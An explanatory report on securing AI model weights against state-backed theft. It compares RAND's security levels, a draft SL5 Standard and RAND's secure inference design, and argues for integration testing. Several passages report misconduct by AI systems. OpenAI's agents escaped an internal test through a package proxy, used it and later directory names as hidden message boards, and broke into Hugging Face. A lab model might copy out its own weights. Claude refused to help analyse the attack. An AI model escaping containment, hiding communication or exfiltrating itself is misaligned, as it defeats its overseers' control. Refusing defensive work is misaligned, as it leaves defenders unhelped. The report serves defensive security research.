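# Protecting AI Model Weights from Theft by States: Written Requirements and Tested Systems

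## What a state would steal, and how protection is graded

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. To set them, a developer uses specialized chips to run vast amounts of text and other data through the model, adjusting the numbers repeatedly until it performs well. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who has those files can run the model and alter it. Weight security is the part of computer security that tries to prevent exfiltration, the unauthorized copying of these files out of the developer's systems. A foreign intelligence service is the hardest opponent to stop, because it can spend years on one target and can bribe, burgle and intercept as well as hack. Since 2024 researchers have written detailed requirements for protecting weights even from such an opponent, but engineers have so far built and tested few of them together.

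### The files and what a copy is worth

Weights are very large grids of numbers, which developers keep mostly in data centers. In a talk titled *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that some copies were still on researchers' own machines and laptops. A leading model fills terabytes (a terabyte is a trillion bytes), according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND (2024). That figure comes from an outside estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, so it is only a rough guide to the models of late 2026. The size of the weights helps the defender, because a thief has to move terabytes over a network or on a storage device, and the defender can watch both. A model's architecture, meaning its design before training, is harder to protect in this way because it is small enough for an engineer to memorize.

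Encryption protects the weights only while nobody is using them. To produce each word of an answer, a chip multiplies the user's input, in numerical form, by the weights, and this gives no useful result if the weights are under ordinary encryption. They must therefore be decrypted somewhere in the system. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft set of requirements for the highest grade of protection, would allow unencrypted weights only inside the accelerator, the chip that runs the model. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers a less protected system, in which an attacker has broken into a server that answers users' queries and can read the unencrypted weights, but has nobody on site to plug in a USB drive. The attacker still has to send the weights out over the server's network connection, and the analysis assumes that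 part of a model is worth far less than the whole.

A thief who copies all the weights avoids most of the cost of the model. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Besides the weights, the thief needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. A state that wanted to use the model widely would need many chips, but it would also need them for a model of its own.

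The developer also loses control of a stolen copy. A company that serves a model over the internet can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts, but these controls don't apply to a thief running the model independently. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that many of the remaining safeguards are in the weights themselves, and Thiergart pointed out that whoever holds the weights can remove the safety training. Theft also appeals to states because it could erase years of a rival's technological lead. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), adds that weights can reveal some of the research ideas used to make them.

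Distillation is a way to copy a model without taking its weights. A developer trains its own model on the answers of somebody else's. According to NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), six Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens from American models this way since late 2024. RAND lists distillation among the attacks on a model, but securing the weight files does not stop it as long as customers can query the model.

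### Attackers and security levels

Most discussion of weight security uses a scale that Nevo and colleagues at RAND built with the help of 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. They first collected 38 attack vectors, techniques that bring a thief closer to the weights, and sorted them into nine categories. Four categories cover familiar hacking: running unauthorized code, misusing credentials, undermining the access control system, and bypassing it. A fifth covers attacks specific to AI, such as a prompt that triggers code on the server. The other four are eavesdropping and reaching into isolated networks; physical entry, up to an armed break-in; tampering with suppliers; and gaining insiders through bribery, extortion or planted job candidates. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these techniques somewhere.

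Any of these categories may give an attacker a way to reach the weights, so securing one does not make up for leaving another open. A thief can bypass excellent protection of one copy by taking a forgotten second copy from a weaker server. The experts scored how feasible each technique was for five classes of operation. They judged eight of the 38 to be probably beyond amateurs, criminals and insiders but within reach of states, so a developer that plans only for criminals can ignore those eight. The scores are least reliable for state theft, because the experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and ordinary hacking but much less about state operations. They disagreed especially about side channels, which leak information through such things as a machine's timing or radio emissions.

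The five classes describe operations rather than countries. Each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 operations of the fourth class a year, and reserves the fifth for a handful of targets. Each class has a matching security level, from SL1 to SL5. The sizes in the table are the rough upper bounds that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint from the 2024 report.

| Level | Operation it should withstand | Rough upper size of the operation | Wording of the definition |
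|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 | "can likely thwart amateur attempts" |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000 | "can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts" |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | "can likely thwart cybercrime syndicates or insider threats" |
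| SL4 | Routine work of leading state services | 100 people, a year, $10 million, plus state resources | "can likely thwart most standard operations" |
| SL5 | The few operations a top state cares about most | 1,000 people, years, $1 billion, plus state resources | "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" |

The first four levels require that a system will "likely" hold against its class of attacker, but SL5 requires only that somebody could plausibly claim it will. A system could therefore meet the SL5 definition and still lose its weights to a determined state. Thiergart and colleagues shorten the SL5 wording to "could plausibly thwart", which is slightly stronger than the original.

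Each level includes everything below it, and the number of independent layers of defense rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. RAND offered these lists as guidance for security teams, not as a standard. In 2024 it judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies. The experts disagreed about how much protection the upper levels provide. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

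Thiergart and colleagues design for that top class. Their attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who work for years on a budget of up to $1 billion and can draw on state infrastructure and on access built up over decades. That access probably matters more than the budget. In RAND's example, a usable flaw in a web browser is estimated to cost $500,000, but an intelligence service that already owns a stock of such flaws can reuse them at little extra cost. The service also has legal cover and can intercept communications networks. A defender therefore has to allow for techniques that nobody outside the attacking service has seen.

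### Thefts on record and present defenses

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. No confirmed case appears to have become public between then and early December 2026. However, RAND counted one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It pointed to a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024.

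The 2026 incident that came closest to weight theft involved Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic judged too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking ability. A handful of people in a private chat group gained access to it in April, on the day it was announced. Fortune (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, wrote that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor and that the group guessed the model's location from details hackers had taken from Mercor, a training startup. Anthropic said it saw no sign of activity beyond the contractor's environment (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The group used the model, but there is no report that it obtained the weights. Someone trying to steal weights could also combine a contractor's login with information from another company's breach.

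The lack of known thefts is weak evidence of safety, because most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. National security experts also told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Few people outside the leading AI developers can estimate how well those companies protect their weights. In May 2025 Thiergart, who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 Standard, estimated that most were at the end of SL2 and on the way to a solid SL3, with the most advanced perhaps starting on parts of SL4 and some others well behind. This was a personal estimate, since the companies do not state their level publicly. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes that placement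 to two unnamed people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes the same newspaper's interview with Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies and said they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

These are judgments, not published audits, and they overlap. *After Mythos*, a policy memo, calls most frontier companies vulnerable to highly capable states, but Rosen co-wrote it with Covino, so it is not independent of the newspaper report. Mehta writes, however, that Anthropic itself acknowledged in an August 2026 risk report that its measures were insufficient against sophisticated insiders and against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Security around SL3 would be decent protection against criminals, but none of these few sources puts a leading developer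 anywhere near SL5.

### How AI changes the threat

RAND's scores describe what attackers could do in 2024, and AI has since taken over part of the attackers' work. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected a break-in that it described as "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system", DW reported. Days later OpenAI revealed that its own models had carried out the attack after escaping an internal test (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). One of them was an unreleased model more capable than the newest public one. In September participants in a bug-hunting program used Anthropic's Claude to break into ChatGPT, according to *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026).

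The attacker classes are defined by headcount, time and money, so they become less reliable if software agents can find flaws that used to take a team months. A criminal group with a third-class budget may then be able to use some fourth-class techniques. The effect should be strongest for attacks on code and credentials, because bribing an employee or opening a locked rack still takes people.

Model weights have also become more valuable to steal. Rosen and Covino point out that developers typically use their most advanced models internally before releasing them, or instead of releasing them, so the most valuable weights may belong to models that outsiders have never seen. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive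 upgrade" in cyber capabilities. Chen was writing about dangers to China, but an agency that rates these models so highly also has a reason to want copies. A strong model used inside a laboratory could also try to copy its own weights out. Thiergart and colleagues treat this as a distinct kind of insider threat, though their first draft contains no measures specific to it.

### Specifications, tests and prototypes

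A security level consists of a goal and a list of measures. Whether a particular data center reaches the goal is a separate question, and four terms help distinguish the possible answers.

A specification, such as the SL5 Standard, is a written statement of what a system must do or contain. A component test checks one measure by itself. For example, an engineer might send data through a device that limits outgoing traffic and confirm that the limit holds. An integration test combines several measures in one system and runs a realistic workload through it. The same limit would then have to hold while encrypted chips behind the device answer queries at a useful speed and staff install updates under the system's access rules.

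A prototype is a working system that engineers build to learn whether a design is feasible and what it costs, not to put it into service. Engineers can run integration tests on a prototype, but serving only a toy model does not count as an integration test. Rosen and Covino propose a project of this type, in which US agencies and industry would set up a small pilot for secure inference (running a finished model to answer queries) to learn whether advanced security measures are practical and what they cost.

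## Two written designs for a data center that resists a state

Two documents from 2026 describe data centers meant to keep model weights from a leading intelligence service. The SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues released as a preliminary draft in March, covers most of an AI laboratory's work: training models, doing research with them and using them internally. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) covers a site that only runs finished models. RAND considers its site buildable today with proven technology, while Thiergart and colleagues write that some of the hardware they need takes years to develop. Much of this difference arises because the two sites do different jobs, but the chips are a problem for both.

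### What existing standards leave out

Both groups could start from SP 800-53, a catalog of numbered security controls that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. Federal agencies and many companies use it. Each control is a short requirement, often with blanks that the organization fills in, such as how often to repeat a check.

*Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the US think tank Foundation for American Innovation, examines how well SP 800-53 and other common standards suit a data center that one company owns and uses only to train frontier models. It concludes that the standards work in the settings they were written for, which do not include AI training. Conventional defenses concentrate on traffic entering and leaving a data center. In a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators inside the building, over links with no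 point where a security device could inspect it. Monitoring tools that work in an office network may not keep up with the volume.

Existing standards also do too little to protect checkpoints, the files saved regularly during a long training run so that work can resume after a failure. Each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. The standards give too little coverage to the management plane, the separate controllers and networks that administrators use to restart machines and update their firmware. An attacker who captures it can spread across the whole cluster. Outside classified settings, the standards rarely recommend adequate protection against eavesdropping on a machine's radio and electrical emissions. They also lack common names for events such as weight theft or checkpoint tampering.

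Companies either treat a training site as an ordinary data center or improvise their own rules. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends overlays, which keep a proven catalog of security controls and add the ones AI sites need. NIST has begun its own analysis of the gaps, in the draft *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026).

### The SL5 Standard as an overlay

The SL5 Standard is an overlay of this type. Its publisher, the Security Level 5 Task Force, is a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025 and draws on engineers from AI companies, government and data center operators. The acknowledgments list senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, with a note that this does not imply endorsement. NIST (2026) scheduled a talk on the overlay for its July workshop on AI data center security.

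Version 0.1 contains 43 controls from ten of the catalog's families. For each one, Thiergart and colleagues reprint the NIST text, add guidance for SL5 and, in some cases, fill in blanks in that text. Ten of the 43 mainly refer to another NIST publication on supply chains. The list is short because it covers only measures that a company must plan years ahead, such as constructing buildings, ordering hardware and setting up a staff vetting program. A complete SL5 overlay would also include most of the controls in existing high-security baselines. The Task Force plans to build it on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

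The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. (The Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months.) A company can change many software settings in that time, but it cannot put up a shielded building or have a new chip designed. The draft therefore lists things to start on before anyone has decided that SL5 is necessary.

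The draft fills some of the gaps in older standards. It requires emissions shielding and encrypted links between accelerators, and it limits how much data can leave the most sensitive area even if monitoring fails. None of its 43 controls deals specifically with checkpoints or with the controllers that administrators use to manage servers, though later versions may cover these. The draft also relies on buyers to get security features into future chips by writing them into purchase contracts, but the Foundation for American Innovation points out that buyers have little leverage because so few companies sell the key AI hardware.

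### Following a request to the weights and back

The design centers on the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped, meaning it has no network connection to the outside. The network contains one or more weight enclaves, the only places where a "covered model" may run. A covered model is one the company has judged capable enough to need SL5 protection. For example, suppose a researcher wants a covered model to suggest an improvement to a training method and then test it on a newly published dataset.

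The dataset first goes to a staging area that is physically separate from the internal systems. Software there checks it for poisoned training data, hidden instructions and other content designed to manipulate a model. Data that passes can move inside, and anything suspicious stays in quarantine. In the draft's overview, outside data waits for both automated checks and human review, but the control itself, AC-4(9), requires human review only for quarantined data and allows the company to review a sample. Thiergart and colleagues do not specify how approved data crosses the air gap. A builder could use disks or a data diode, which lets data pass in only one direction.

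The researcher works in a hardened room, which may be in a different city from the accelerators because the SL5 Network can connect several sites over encrypted links. The request travels across this network to a weight enclave. The draft calls the enclaves air-gapped too, which can only mean they have no connection to the outside world, because a controlled interface has to let requests and approved code in and answers out.

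The enclave has much stricter rules than the rest of the network. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may open an interactive coding session. Each request arrives encrypted. The accelerator decrypts it, computes the answer and encrypts the answer before the server around it can read anything. A hardware cap limits how much data can leave each second, so software in the enclave may then shorten the answer, for instance by removing the model's intermediate reasoning.

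If the answer contains a plan and some experimental code, the code runs outside the enclave, in a confined environment with few privileges, without first needing full human review. Thiergart and colleagues allow this so that AI systems can write and run experiments quickly. If an experiment needs direct access to the weights, as fine-tuning does, its code must be tested and signed before it runs in the enclave. That could seriously burden researchers who change their code many times a day.

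The researcher can read the result on the SL5 Network, but none of the controls specifies how a result would leave that network, for example to appear in a paper. Customers cannot query a covered model there either, because no part of the network is publicly accessible. Thiergart and colleagues designed the network mainly for a company close to automating its own AI research, which they expect to get more value from using its best models internally than from selling access to them. A company that also wanted to sell access to the same model would have to run a copy elsewhere, and a thief could try to steal that copy instead.

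Enclaves at different sites are not allowed to connect directly over a network. Any transfer that exceeds the outbound cap must travel on encrypted physical media. This complicates training one model across several sites, because the sites normally exchange updates throughout the run. The draft suggests that one type of training might work with a daily exchange on physical media, but it calls the idea speculative.

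### The blanks in SC-7(10)

The control most directly concerned with weight theft is SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". It extends SC-7, the catalog's control on protecting a system's boundary. Under NIST's text, an organization must prevent the exfiltration of information and conduct exfiltration tests at a frequency it sets.

Thiergart and colleagues add a lot of guidance on prevention. They say builders should use hardware to cap the flow of data out of each weight enclave, at a level that makes stealing the weights "infeasible within acceptable time scales". They state their main assumption, which is that the model is much larger than the outputs people need from it. Where this is not true, the company needs other controls, which Thiergart and colleagues do not name. They say builders should also monitor traffic, including for data hidden in innocent-looking messages, but the cap is meant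 to work even if the monitoring misses something.

The overlay adds nothing about testing. It does not set a frequency, describe a test or define a failing result. It also gives no number for the cap or for the acceptable time scale. Under the document's general rule, a company chooses any value that the overlay leaves blank. Other controls do contain numbers. Companies must rescreen staff every 13 to 18 months, depending on their access, and enclave racks must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels across a stated range of frequencies.

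SC-7(10) leaves builders a lot of freedom in setting the cap. For a two-terabyte model, a builder who wants a complete copy to take ten years to leak would set it at about 6 kilobytes per second, while one who considers 30 days long enough would set it more than a hundred times higher, at about 770 kilobytes per second. The SL5 attacker can work for years, which is a strong argument for the lower cap, but the control does not require it. The control also leaves open whether several enclaves holding the same model must share one allowance. If four enclaves each had a full allowance, a thief with access to all of them could take a different quarter of the model from each and finish in a quarter of the time.

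The tests could differ just as widely. One company might send a dummy file through the limiter when the site opens, confirm the speed stays below the cap, and never repeat the test. Another might pay a skilled team to spend months trying to get weights out by any route, and bring the team back after every major change. Both could say they had run exfiltration tests as often as they had chosen to.

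It is reasonable to leave some of this open in a first draft, because models differ in size and a cap chosen in 2026 might not suit the models of 2028. Organizations also normally set some values themselves under SP 800-53. But this means the same company sets the limit, designs the test and decides whether it has passed. An outsider who learned that two companies both met SC-7(10) would know very little about how well either protects its weights.

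### Questions the Task Force has not settled

Thiergart and colleagues list three open questions that could change the whole design. The first is whether private companies can vet their staff well enough or need government help, perhaps through new legal powers. The second is whether anyone can reliably detect data manipulated by a sophisticated attacker. The draft requires screening, although by its own account the best available methods are not good enough and a research breakthrough may never come. The third is whether the links between sites can be protected against a state. Each link must have at least two encryption devices in a row, from different suppliers, but the Task Force is still unsure whether this would be enough. If it is not, training across distant sites might be impossible under these rules.

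An appendix adds 14 narrower questions.

| Area | What version 0.1 leaves open |
|---|---|
| Chips | Whether suitable accelerators will be available in time; whether checks on the sequence of operations are feasible for training, inference and research |
| Encryption | Whether devices validated to a demanding commercial standard are sufficient, or whether the threat calls for equipment certified by the National Security Agency |
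| Buildings | How to classify secure areas for emissions; how to isolate shared power, cooling and fire suppression; how much shielding racks need; whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building; whether a company's own certification of its site gives real assurance |
| Networks | How low to set the outbound cap; how to provide backup for encryption devices that block all traffic when they fail |
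| Staff | How to screen non-US citizens and staff abroad to an equivalent standard; how much monitoring is feasible under strict state privacy laws, such as those of California and Illinois |
| Data and supply chain | How to test and certify detectors of manipulated content; how to keep track of screening when models start to accept a new type of data |

Engineers could answer several of these questions, including those about shielding, backup encryption and the cap, by building something and measuring it. Others depend on legislators or government agencies. The question about accelerators probably matters most for the timetable, because chipmakers have to include the required security features before a design goes to manufacture. Thiergart and colleagues say that current commercial chips fall short. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, depends partly on the server's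 main processor. A company that first asks for more secure chips in 2028 is unlikely to have them by 2029.

### RAND's inference data center

RAND's secure inference data center has a narrower purpose. It holds trained models and answers queries with them, and its software stays fixed. RAND intends it to reach SL5 and to protect the weights, the algorithms and the data involved in each query. The design divides the site into strictly separated parts and uses data diodes to force data to flow one way. The parts communicate through formally verified protocols, meaning protocols mathematically proven to meet a written specification.

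A site that answers queries needs at least one path for incoming queries and another for outgoing answers. If a diode makes each path one-way, an attacker who gains control of the machine that receives answers cannot use that same path to send commands back to the model. But the diode on the outgoing path will carry stolen weights as readily as answers unless something else restricts what goes through it. Diodes also rule out the usual network protocols, in which the receiver confirms that each piece of data has arrived. Much of the site's security therefore depends on the protocols between its parts, which is a good reason to verify them formally.

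Formal verification is easiest when a system is small and rarely changes, so RAND recommends a minimal set of purpose-built features. Its method covers everything from the initial concept down to the circuits. A proof establishes only that a system meets its specification, for example that a protocol never forwards the wrong type of message. It doesn't rule out errors in the specification or attacks outside it, such as bribing a technician.

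*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) outlines how designers arrive at such a site. Comer works at RAND, and the presentation, from March, is probably about the same project or a closely related one, although they do not say so. They used a safety engineering method that starts from the losses a system must prevent instead of a list of possible attacks. They listed the steps in running an AI data center, cut every step and feature they could do without, and then defined constraints on what remained. After several rounds, they had a design for a custom-built site with fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries and very few people present. Users would have to accept delays and interruptions.

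RAND acknowledges that limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted access make the design unsuitable for general use, and recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Emergency response is a surprising use if the service is as intermittent as the one in the March presentation. The August design may be available more of the time, or RAND may mean emergency work that can wait.

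Comer and Young also conclude that adding controls to a general-purpose system has "limited upside", though their presentation gives no evidence for this. The conclusion challenges the overlay approach, which adds controls to an existing catalog. It applies only partly to the SL5 Standard, whose air gap and weight enclaves amount to a new layout, but researchers on the SL5 Network would still need general-purpose computers to write and test code.

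### How much the difference in scope explains

Fixed software removes one of the hardest problems in the SL5 Standard. Thiergart and colleagues worry that an attacker who controls a server could leak the weights by making an accelerator run a series of individually permitted operations. They describe two possible defenses. The chip's firmware could check that operations run only in an approved order, which would probably require the chipmaker's help. Alternatively, the company could merge many operations into a few larger programs, verify that no combination of these can leak anything, and allow nothing else to run. The second defense does not depend on the chipmaker. It would be hard to maintain in a research lab, where the code changes constantly, but it suits a site that performs the same calculations for every query.

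An inference site also avoids the problems that come with training. It doesn't need to save checkpoints of long training runs or exchange updates with distant sites. It doesn't take in huge datasets that might be poisoned, although a malicious query could still cause trouble. Fewer people need to enter it, and they don't have to be researchers who know the company's latest ideas. Protecting those ideas is a large task, and RAND has a separate framework for it with 44 attack vectors.

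The difference in scope does not solve the problem with the chips, because an accelerator needs the weights in unencrypted form to answer a query, just as it does in training. The SL5 Standard requires tamper protection and memory that the accelerator controls for every accelerator in a weight enclave, including those that only run finished models. Today's commercial chips do not meet these requirements, so a site that used them would fail the SL5 Standard even if it only did inference. RAND's claim that proven technology is sufficient must therefore depend on protection around the chips (such as partitions and restricted access), on specially made hardware, or on accepting a risk that the Task Force does not accept. In a proposal for the Institute for Progress, some of the researchers behind RAND's 2024 report called for a national effort to reach SL5 and included hardware security among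 its key needs.

The two timetables are also closer than they first appear. RAND says that the technology exists, not that a finished plan does, and it recommends that interested organizations begin detailed design and prototyping now. The Task Force's target of 2028 or 2029 includes time for construction and purchasing, and it applies to companies that must keep training models in the meantime. RAND is more optimistic about SL5 than it was in 2024, probably in good part because its new assessment covers a much smaller job.

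A secure inference site could be useful well before a secure research site is ready, but it cannot protect a model during training. The weights have to come from the developer's own systems. If those systems are only around SL3, where the Financial Times report placed OpenAI and Anthropic, a state might steal the weights before they reach the SL5 site.

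## Why a written requirement has to be tested in a working system

A company could follow either of these designs closely and still have an insecure site. The case for building and testing a system rests on four claims. Documents list requirements one at a time, but attackers look for gaps between them. Security measures can interfere with each other and with the work the system has to do. Staff in a hurry skip steps that slow them down. Nobody can tell from a document alone what a measure will cost or how long it will take to put in place. Each claim has recent examples, although most come from commercial systems whose owners were not trying to stop a state.

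### Small faults that combine

The most detailed examples come from GPU clouds, companies that rent out AI chips in their data centers. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that rates these companies, tested 32 clusters from 25 of them between April and July 2026. According to *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), the testers compared software versions with public lists of known flaws, examined how providers had set up their networks and storage, and, rather than invent new attacks, tried published ones, some of them more than three years old.

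In the worst case, a provider ran several customers' programs on the same machines, although the maker of the software that kept them apart advised against it. The software on the cluster was more than two years out of date. The internal network did not properly block traffic between customers, and the program that starts jobs on each machine had a public internet address. In an afternoon, the testers built an attack that ran their code in another customer's area, using a second account of their own as the target. One of the real customers on those machines sold access to AI models, and an attacker could have read its users' prompts or changed the answers they received.

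An auditor with a checklist might have rated each of these faults as minor. They were dangerous because there was no further barrier to stop an attacker who exploited one. Elsewhere, a second layer did help. On several providers' machines, the testers broke out of a container, a lightweight wrapper that isolates one program from others, but were still inside a virtual machine that separated them from the physical server. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine.

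These tests do not show how common such faults are, because Nanos and colleagues describe striking cases without counting how many of the 25 providers had each one. They also don't report which providers held security certificates, so the results don't show whether certification helps. Leading AI developers usually rent whole machines and give the cloud company little access to them, which protects the developers from some of these problems.

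Gaps can also appear when every part works as its maker intended. Nvidia's BlueField network cards are small computers with their own operating systems, and cloud providers use them to keep customers' traffic separate. By default, the card accepts commands from the administrator of the server it is plugged into. This is reasonable in a company's own data center, but in a GPU cloud the administrator is often the customer, who can then reach the controls meant to restrict customers. The testers had checked only a handful of providers for this problem and had already found at least one exposed server. Wiping the server before the next customer arrives does not solve the problem, because any tampering stays on the card.

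Something similar happened inside OpenAI in the weeks before its agents broke into Hugging Face. The agents trained without internet access, and a proxy server fetched the software packages they needed. Nanos and colleagues summarize OpenAI's account of what followed. On May 8 an agent discovered that it could write files to the proxy, and within days other agents were using it as a message board. On May 26 they got onto the internet through a flaw in the proxy. OpenAI noticed on July 4, after the agents had used the proxy so heavily that it failed, and the company fixed the flaws and cleared the messages. By July 8 the agents had a new message board, hidden in the names of directories.

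OpenAI had blocked direct connections and provided an approved source of packages, and each measure looks sensible on its own. The weight enclaves that Thiergart and colleagues propose also need an approved way in for code and a way out for answers. A test of an enclave's isolation would have to include those paths, with something inside actively trying to misuse them.

### Measures that get in each other's way

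On one of the rented clusters, the provider tried to isolate the testers' four machines on the fast internal network that connects the chips. It correctly put them in a private partition but also left them in the default partition, which contained every machine on the network. These settings let the testers see 80 machines and also caused a basic connectivity test between their own four to fail. A reviewer who saw only the private partition in a configuration plan could easily have approved the setup.

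Cisco's *Secure AI Factory Case Study* (2026) describes a quite different conflict, in which a measure meant to protect privacy made another measure harder to check. Cisco built a secure AI system in its Atlanta lab from ten servers and 16 GPUs. It sells much of the equipment, so the study is poor evidence of how well the products work, but it does show what problems came up when engineers put them together. To keep users' prompts on site, Cisco ran its prompt-inspection software locally and managed it from the cloud. In that arrangement the software does not support red-team tests that adapt over several turns of a conversation, so Cisco could run only single-turn tests.

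Monitoring also competed for resources. Security software on one of the two clusters produced roughly 130,000 to 160,000 events a day. Because capacity was limited, Cisco had not yet sent the equivalent logs from the other cluster to its analysis system. The lab had only ten servers, which is tiny by frontier AI standards, so a builder who requires full monitoring at a large site should measure early how much data the monitoring produces.

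Safety measures in AI models can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face was investigating the July break-in, Anthropic's Claude models refused to help analyze the attack, so Hugging Face turned to a Chinese open-weight model. Nanos and colleagues note that Hugging Face had an interest in telling this story because its business depends on open models, but they had similar trouble when they asked leading models to help reproduce known flaws. A team defending a secure site would want to test before an emergency whether its AI tools will help with such work.

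### Shortcuts, costs and delays

The provider with the faulty partitions had also left out a key that stops a rogue machine from reconfiguring network devices. When the testers asked, the provider said it had not finished setting up the cluster and had been in a rush to hand over the machines. The provider also used a single key to give its staff administrator access to every machine in the cluster. This is convenient for maintenance, but a thief who stole that key would have the same access.

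A company can have good written rules about keys and still have this problem. *AI Security Priorities* predicts that people who have to approve AI agents' actions will similarly tire of constant requests and start approving them without proper checks. Researchers at an SL5 site could also be tempted to bypass the rule that code must be tested and signed before it runs next to the weights. Both are predictions, and the cluster case shows only that a provider cut corners before a deadline. Nobody in these examples had to work for months under rules as strict as SL5's. A test of how people behave under such rules would need real researchers with real deadlines, because volunteers who come in for a day have little reason to cheat.

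Costs and delays are equally hard to predict. Almost any security standard requires companies to keep their software up to date. After the SemiAnalysis tests, one provider closed a serious hole within a week. The provider with the shared machines took a few months and several reminders, although the repair was mostly a software upgrade. Only a handful of providers tracked security announcements automatically, and most of the others updated once a month or less often.

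Estimates vary much more for equipment that does not exist yet. *AI Security Priorities* reports that leading firms expect to need between 18 months and four years to develop hardware that resists physical tampering by a state. It also proposes a special module for holding weights, which should slow the model by less than 10%. Developers can confirm these figures only by building and testing the hardware.

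### Different checks answer different questions

Suppose a company requires its network to block every connection between programs except those it has approved. Cisco has such a rule in its Atlanta system. An auditor could confirm that the rule exists and is switched on. In a component test, an engineer would attempt a forbidden connection, which Cisco says it had not yet done. In an integration test, engineers would repeat the attempt while the system was busy answering queries, and again after a software update. A red team, a group of specialists hired to attack the system, might ignore the blocked connections and look for an approved one to misuse, as OpenAI's agents did with the proxy.

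| Method | What the checkers examine | What a good result shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | Documents, settings and interviews, compared with a list | The company has adopted the listed measures | Gaps between measures; requirements missing from the list |
| Component test | One device or program | It works under the test conditions | Trouble caused by other parts of the system |
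| Integration test | Several measures together, under a realistic workload | They work together, at a speed and cost that engineers can measure | Attacks nobody tried; problems that appear only at a larger size |
| Red-team exercise | The working system, under attack | This team did not succeed with the time and permissions it had | Attackers with more skill, time or access |
| Hazard analysis | A model of the system, often before construction | Designers have considered how the system could cause a loss | Faults in construction and everyday use |
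| Formal proof | A precise model of some code or a circuit | A property holds in every case the model covers | Errors in the specification; parts outside the proof |

Some audits are much more thorough than others. *AI Security Priorities* recommends that auditors test whether security measures work instead of relying on documents. It notes that the field has many security standards but few agreed ways to check them. It also warns that companies may concentrate on whatever auditors measure, and recommends research on whether companies with good audit results suffer fewer incidents.

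The Atlanta study shows that a design can be far more complete than the working system. Cisco surrounds its AI programs with five nested boundaries and writes that a compromised program would have to cross all five to send data to the internet. But Cisco acknowledges that the outer two were not yet in force, because engineers had installed the firewall without configuring it. It also says it confirmed that the local inspection of prompts worked but did not independently record outgoing traffic to prove that no prompts left the site. That recording would be one of the most important measurements for a site that protects weights.

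Hazard analysis starts before there is anything to attack. Comer and Young used a method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for their AI data center. An analyst describes the system as a set of controllers, people or machines, that give commands and receive feedback, then works out when each command could lead to a loss. At a weight enclave, one command might be to release an encrypted disk for transfer to another site. This would be dangerous if the disk held more than the person releasing it believed, so the designers would need a way to check its contents.

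Comer and Young treated the data center as a kind of factory and worked out how it should operate before choosing its equipment. This let them weigh protection against what users needed. In their slides, they credit the approach with cutting some executive work from two months to two days, but they don't say what the work was or list the hazards found. The method needs experts in each subject, and a skilled facilitator when a team departs from the standard procedure. Engineers can use an analysis like this to decide which combinations to test, but it won't find a setting that a technician later gets wrong.

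### Could formal proof replace testing?

Engineers can test a system in only some of the situations it might face, while a formal proof covers every situation in its model of the system. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that engineers could use proofs to guarantee that limits on exfiltration always hold. If they could do this for a whole data center, they would have much less reason to test it.

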